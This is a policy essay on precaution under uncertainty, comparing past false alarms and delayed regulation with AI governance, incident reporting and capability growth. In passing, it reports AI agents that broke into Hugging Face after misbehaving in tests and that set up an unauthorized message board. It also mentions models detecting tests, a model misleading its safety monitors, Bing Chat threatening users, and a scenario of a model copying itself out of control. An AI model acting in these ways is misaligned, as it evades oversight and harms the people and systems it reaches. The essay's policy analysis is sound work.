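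All four false alarms happened in the United States. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided to have extra corn planted in case a crop disease returned in force, but it didn't. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. In 1977 it required warnings on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that isn't relevant to humans. For years after the late 1960s, regulators held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

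Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently. More seriously, their standard makes false alarms rare almost by definition, because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. When they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from four to 36.

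The first criterion also excludes alarms that did harm without leading to any regulation. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, even though no health agency had restricted the vaccine.

Nuclear power shows how hard it can be to judge the harm done by precaution. The policy scholar John Graham argued that precaution following the 1979 Three Mile Island accident halted new American reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, largely for financial reasons. This greatly weakens Graham's explanation, but it doesn't show that the later fear of reactors did no harm.

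Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with harms that regulators missed. Their study can't establish this, because its 88 cases come from critics' complaints rather than a sample of regulations. It does show that many of the critics' favorite examples of false alarms are poor ones. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that governments can quickly correct over-regulation, but the United States kept the saccharin warning until 2000.

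### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign shows how a reasonable precaution can go wrong. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40–50 million people. Scientists believed that every earlier new flu strain had caused a major epidemic, and they expected this one to return the following winter.

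President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he later explained. The gamble looked good at the time because the 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could prevent costs that large, a 3.5% chance of another such pandemic was enough to justify the spending, even without counting the lives saved.

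The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the campaign because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. They had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. According to figures that Hansen and Tickner cite, the campaign cost federal, state and local governments about $124 million, and the lawsuits probably added another $100 million.

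The government could have produced the vaccine and stored it until the virus reappeared, as one member of the advisory committee suggested. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long. That was a fair concern, because when a pandemic struck in 1957, people had received only a quarter of the available doses. But the committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers had also infected six volunteers with the virus, and four developed only minor symptoms. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, even in hindsight. But ordering the vaccine was much easier to justify than injecting millions of healthy people before anyone had seen a second outbreak.

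### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Bengio and colleagues call this choice between acting and waiting, when applied to AI, the "evidence dilemma." They report that tests before release don't reliably predict how an AI system will behave in use. Models have also become better at detecting tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know private. A government that waits may therefore learn less than it expects, and the systems it is studying may become more capable in the meantime.

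Bengio and colleagues don't recommend particular policies, and their evidence stops before December 2025, so it leaves out the break-ins of 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the work, went further in an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He argued that evidence was now appearing for several risks that had been only theoretical a year earlier, and that it was up to policymakers to act next.

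Governments can do more than restrict AI or wait, which makes the dilemma less severe. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay on AI governance, proposes building the institutional capacity to govern advanced AI before anyone knows which rules will be needed. The proposal assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years. If that assumption proves wrong, the government will have paid for some unnecessary expertise, which is a fairly cheap mistake. But the capacity protects people only if it is used, and officials would still have to decide when to use it.

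### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that strong evidence may fail to appear if policymakers demand it before regulating AI at all. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these can reduce the uncertainty.

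Their example of missing evidence is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Companies also have a legal reason not to record risks, since an engineer's written warning can be used against them in court. If the law required every developer to document its risks, a company could no longer protect itself by writing nothing down.

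Casper and colleagues propose 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, only the EU required incident reports, although Brazil had proposed requiring them.

They criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence. The article did not disclose that five of the 17 had ties to companies that regulation might affect. That is a good reason to read it carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. The two groups also agree more than the criticism suggests. Bommasani and colleagues call for incident reporting too, though without giving regulators a specific role, and most process rules are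 not highly committal.

The comparison with tobacco has a similar limit. Tobacco companies demanded more evidence in bad faith, but makers of harmless products would demand it too, so the demand doesn't show whether a product is dangerous.

Opponents of the 15 measures object that they would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the reports persuade lawmakers to go further, the stricter rules will be based on evidence. The first reply is weaker for small companies, which have made no such promises. Process rules can also fail to produce useful evidence, as happened when companies submitted incomplete dossiers under the EU's chemicals law. An AI reporting rule would need inspectors who can check what companies submit.

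### Resilience or restriction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose drastic early restrictions on AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as earlier technologies did, and people to remain in control of it. They would reject a calculation like 0.3 × (10 + *D*) for an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has comparable records or a precise model for AI catastrophes, so experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

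This criticism of the numbers is fair, but a government that waits is still making a judgment about them. If acting costs 10 and the possible damage is 1,000, waiting is cheaper only when the probability of harm is below about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this reasoning can justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster is large enough. Both points are right, so the decision depends heavily on how plausible the harm is.

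Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Some of their measures, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and mandatory reports of harmful events, would help on almost any view of AI. They also support "evidence-seeking policies". Their proposals therefore overlap heavily with those of Casper and colleagues. Casper, Kapoor and Narayanan all contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*.

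The disagreement is over *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licenses or banning models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would be nearly impossible to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread. They also fear that limits would leave society dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

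In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI justifies extraordinary measures because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. They disagree, and point to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They add that downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions can gain very little time.

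The encryption case is a good warning about overreach, but it is only one case, chosen because the restriction looks foolish now. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, partly agrees with their policies but objects that a gradual start doesn't prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. A review in Jotwell, an online legal journal, notes that their argument does not cover laws against harms that already exist, such as deepfakes.

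The break-ins of 2026 are a harder problem for the case for waiting, because OpenAI's agents had first misbehaved in tests, and OpenAI soon resumed the tests. The agents went on to break into Hugging Face. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had reasoned that a system that pursued its instructions too literally would fail first in some minor setting, and that its developer would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They also object that restrictions punish toolmakers for what criminals do with their tools, but this objection has little force when a developer's own agents carry out the break-in.

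Building resilience also takes money and time, because hospitals, schools, power companies and many government agencies have to improve their defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has a poor record of organizing such work. Resilience also helps less with damage that nobody can repair. But a country that relied only on restrictions would be badly exposed if a dangerous model leaked. The two approaches can work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that briefly limiting access to a new model may help by giving defenders time to prepare.

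## Whether AI harms will meet a longer or shorter delay

Waiting for evidence about AI is much riskier if institutions would take decades to respond to a proven harm than if they would take weeks. AI resembles earlier technologies in some ways that affect how quickly institutions respond, and differs in others. Most of these similarities and differences affect only part of the delay. Better records, for example, may help investigators find a cause sooner without making governments any quicker to act on it.

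### Reasons to expect a longer delay

When several AI systems interact, there may be no single fault to find. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe German petrol stations where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose, although no companies had agreed to raise them. Each program, examined alone, might have seemed to work as intended. This would lengthen the recognition delay, but governments can sometimes act without settling the cause. The trading pauses introduced after the Flash Crash, for example, were triggered by price alone. That approach needs a quantity that someone already measures and a level that is clearly abnormal, which stock markets have but courts and schools that use AI usually don't.

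AI developers also hold most of the evidence, and outsiders who see it may not be free to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. METR did have the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, a warning that readers of Robert Kehoe's research on lead did not have.

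Dependence on general-purpose systems would mainly lengthen the decision and effect delays. A hospital, a bank and a tax office may all use the same language model, so a regulator who ordered its withdrawal would disrupt services that had nothing to do with the harm. Safety experts fear that oversight will become harder to impose as AI spreads, according to The Indian Express. Customers can often switch to a competing model much faster than builders could replace asbestos. But switching won't help if the competing models have the same flaw, and it is risky if nobody has tested the replacement.

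Rivalry between states discourages governments from acting alone. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents met in Washington and did not agree on safety protocols for AI. The Indian Express also reports that European commissioners were unsure whether stricter rules would hurt Europe if other countries did not follow. But rivals can still reach agreements, as the Soviet Union and Western countries did when they negotiated two nuclear conventions within months of Chernobyl. Governments can also regulate what companies sell in their own markets. Chesterman (2026) stresses in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states still have strong powers over markets, infrastructure and companies. National rules give limited protection against a model developed abroad, however, just as Sweden's ban on CFC aerosols could not stop other countries' CFCs from damaging the ozone above Sweden.

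Many regulators also lack staff. The European Commission office that enforces much of the AI Act has about 40 people in its AI safety unit, and the act's 60-member scientific panel did not exist until June 2026. The EU has since amended the law to provide more resources. Extra staff should speed up investigations, but they can't remove every obstacle. The SEC is much larger, and it still took ten years to get its audit trail running.

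### Reasons to expect a shorter delay

AI systems usually leave records of what they do, so investigators may not have to wait decades for a pattern of illness to emerge, as they did with asbestos. Someone still has to read those records, and that can take time. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach in its own records, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest break-in, though both delays were short compared with those in the earlier cases. Records are less useful for diffuse harm, since even a complete set of chatbot transcripts could not show whether chatbots had raised the suicide rate. People can also download some models and run them on their own computers, where neither the developer nor a regulator can monitor them.

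Only a few companies train the most capable models, which gives regulators few firms to supervise, but a handful of rich companies can also organize against a rule more easily than thousands of small ones. The number of organizations that can match any given level of ability also grows quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Two years after GPT-3's release, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Controls on developers therefore work best soon after a dangerous ability appears. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to prepare for its spread by making misuse harder, protecting likely targets and planning how to repair the damage.

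CFCs remain in the air for decades, but a company can switch off an online model within hours, which could nearly eliminate the effect delay for some harms. Character.AI, for instance, stopped offering open-ended chats to minors before any court had ruled against it. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and switching off a system does not undo the harm it has done. Robodebt's victims waited years for compensation after the government stopped income averaging.

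AI may also help with the investigation. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to classify what people did after AI incidents. When checked against human judgments on a sample of 200 incidents, the model was right 87% of the time about what had been done and 79% of the time about who had done it. The human coders agreed with one another 93% and 90% of the time. Sorting news reports is much easier than finding the cause of a failure, but today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo and can read more records than any human team. They still can't examine records that a company withholds, and they can be misled, as some of Anthropic's monitors were when they accepted a model's mistaken belief that its targets were simulated.

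### The European Union's reporting rule

The EU did not wait for an AI disaster before it passed a reporting law. Article 73 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. A serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

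- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have between two and 15 days to report a serious AI incident, depending on its type, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). They must report once a causal link is reasonably likely, without waiting for proof. One aim of the rule is to detect risks early, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

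But lawmakers then postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | Commission publishes draft guidance on Article 73 |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force |
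| 2 August 2026 | Original start date for most high-risk rules; Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for uses such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for AI in products such as medical devices and toys |

Sources disagree about when Article 73 applies. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the law, still gives August 2026, while Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028. The later dates are more likely to be right in practice. Although the Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 itself, the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

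The EU has adopted a rule before the harm, but companies probably don't have to follow it yet. Some may never have to, because the act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption doesn't apply to systems meant for public authorities.

A separate duty to report incidents already covers the largest general-purpose models, and the Omnibus did not delay it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even this duty may not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test.

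Fernández Ashman and colleagues have a deeper objection to the draft guidance on Article 73, which they say assumes that one system causes an incident in a single event. They point to a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group gave the model its work in small, harmless-looking tasks. No single task would clearly have required a report. Interacting systems create a similar problem because each company sees only its own part. If five companies' pricing programs push up prices together, all five may believe they have nothing to report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want the guidance to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents, which would help when no company sees the whole problem.

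*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for when an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten incidents to look for gaps. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, but harm that accumulates from many small cases was harder to classify. In one of the ten incidents, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images of people an hour at its peak. A regulator that assessed each image separately might never have found that the threshold for a serious incident was met.

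Gomez and colleagues found that the AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model must be reported only if it leads to harm such as an injury. Other fields have solved parts of this problem. EU rules tell financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same cause, and international health rules require countries to report even one case of smallpox. For continuing harms, such as distress among chatbot users, Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators track the usual rate and step in when cases rise abnormally above it. They chose and classified the ten incidents themselves, so their study shows how reporting rules can fail but not how often.

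In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the act places excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the Omnibus bought time but made mostly cosmetic changes. Her criticism is compatible with the others, because a law can burden the makers of individual products heavily and still miss the harm their products do together.

### How far AI can advance during a delay

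A delay matters more when the technology is changing quickly. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, a delay of *L* months multiplies it by:

2^(*L*/*d*)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that AI's "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. At that rate of doubling, the time horizon would grow about threefold during a six-month delay and about 100-fold during a two-year delay.

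The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) earlier estimated it at 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and 6.5 months over a longer period.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days (Flash Crash to first trading pauses) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 16 months (EU postponement of the first high-risk rules) | 22 | 13 | 5.6 |
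| 2 years | About 100 | 48 | 13 |

In November 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours. A hundredfold increase would bring it to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. This assumes that the trend continues, which becomes less believable the longer the delay. Over the 13 years between the CFC warning and the Montreal Protocol, the formula gives an increase by a factor of about 11 trillion, which is meaningless as a forecast.

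Time horizons are also hard to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for one model was 5 to 66 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests exaggerate what AI can do in real work, which is messier and harder to grade. Internal data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support him on what AI can do now. The company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, which implies a time horizon of around three hours rather than 27.

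Naam also argues that the real-world figure is growing much more slowly. OpenAI's published success rates are too coarse to settle this. In March the agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have nearly quadrupled it, which the data can neither confirm nor rule out.

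All these figures measure capability, not harm. An agent that can work for twice as long does not necessarily do twice as much damage, because damage also depends on its safeguards, the systems it can reach and how people use it. Better models can also help defenders.

The calculation does show how quickly evidence about AI can go out of date. Asbestos fibers were the same in 1965 as in 1898, so old studies remained useful. A study of the AI agents of 2026 may be a poor guide to the agents in use when a rule based on it takes effect. This is a bigger problem for limits on particular abilities than for rules on reporting and testing, which can apply to whatever model a company is using.

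### What has followed past AI incidents

Collections of AI incidents show how often anything changed after a harm became public. Xiao and colleagues studied 1,060 incidents added to the AIAAIC repository before December 2024. Volunteers compile the repository mainly from news reports. An incident could have more than one response.

| What followed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
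| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

The 7% figure for changes in law or policy includes changes to companies' own policies, such as TikTok's decision to publish its privacy policy in Dutch. Regulators and other government bodies took part in 54 of the 79 changes, or about 5% of all incidents.

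Small percentages like these are sensitive to classification errors. If GPT-4 Turbo wrongly reported a change of law or policy in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 29 of the 79 changes would be false. News reports also miss repairs that companies make quietly, so the share of design changes may be too low. Recent incidents had little time to lead to a new law. A low share doesn't necessarily mean that institutions failed, because many incidents are too minor to need legislation and one law can address hundreds of incidents.

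*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in another collection, the AI Incident Database. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports in which a developer or user of an AI system publicly responds to an incident. They had tagged reports for only 48 incidents, and five of those reports met the database's definition of an official response. All five promised improvement, but none explained what the company had learned or would do differently. One was Microsoft's response about its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist messages within a day of its release.

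Richards and colleagues found little sign that institutions act faster when everyone knows who is responsible. The same organization had both built and used the AI system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Nobody knew who had built or used the system in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices. After fake nude pictures of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organized, the police investigated and people called for new laws. The harm was easy to understand and the victims were sympathetic, which may have mattered more than knowing whom to blame.

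These comparisons rest on only 48 incidents. The database relies mostly on English-language media, and a few editors submitted many of its reports. Neither study measured how long responses took, so neither can show whether institutions respond faster to AI than they did to earlier technologies.

### Whether a warning shot would be enough

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by Mengesha, reports that many researchers expect strict AI rules to become politically possible only after a harmful incident or a near miss. Chesterman thinks that major changes to international institutions require a crisis, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. But his examples are crises that led to new institutions, and many crises did not. Governments can also act without a catastrophe. The EU adopted its AI Act without one, and the Montreal Protocol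 followed 13 years of negotiation and national bans.

Companies have sometimes taken precautions without an incident to prompt them, too. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models with more knowledge of dangerous weapons. OpenAI, for example, could not rule out that its models would help someone create a biological weapon.

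The break-ins of 2026 have had mixed effects. At OpenAI, researchers' work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and faster after the Hugging Face breach. The company also hired more people for this work, so the breach explains only part of the increase. In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill on safety testing in April, after Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The Indian Express reported in late September that, even after the break-ins, neither this bill nor dozens of others on AI safety was expected to get a vote soon.

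People who doubt that warning shots will work point out that the cause of an incident may remain in dispute. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to prove that an AI model had helped someone design a virus. The public may also get used to harm that grows gradually. A government that suffers an AI-assisted attack might respond by buying more AI for defense. And a convincing incident might come too late, when many people already have the dangerous technology.

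Two cyberattacks that did not involve AI suggest that disruption to daily life gets more attention than technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack drew little lasting attention outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down and drivers queued for petrol. Within three weeks the US government ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks within 12 hours. American officials also had more reason to act on the second attack because it happened in the United States.

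The order was also narrow, like the trading pauses of 2010. A reporting rule or a pause is quick to write and can address the incident that prompted it. A warning shot is much less likely to lead to quick action on a larger danger that it only hints at, especially if experts still disagree about the remedy.

### Agreeing on responses in advance

Governments and companies could shorten the decision delay by settling in advance what they will do. Mengesha points out that the leading developers already have safety policies with thresholds at which they must add protections or withhold a model. But these policies mainly concern prevention inside one company. A cloud provider, a power company or a government can't learn from them what the others will do if prevention fails.

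Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would describe possible crises, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan that specifies what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and test them in drills. Some plans could stay confidential.

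Companies have little reason to volunteer plans that commit them to act when a trigger they have set is met, because they would bear the cost of a benefit spread across society. A precise promise also limits what managers can do later. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing resources or government contracts. Companies could also post a bond, money they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

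DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs shows why the details of an if-then plan matter. The promise was loosely such a plan, but it was vague about the evidence required, and the company did not announce a phase-out until 1988, 14 years after making it. The stock market's trading halts, by contrast, have a numerical trigger and an automatic response, and they worked as written on four days in March 2020.

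Most AI incidents will be harder to define than a 7% fall in share prices. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff decided to let the hacking test continue even though they had found the agents' message board. A plan that required them to stop whenever agents communicated without permission would have made that mistake less likely. But a regulator could enforce such a plan only if it learned that the trigger had been met, and the evidence would usually be in the company's own records. No government has tried the registry, and its scenarios would probably miss some failures because nobody had imagined them.
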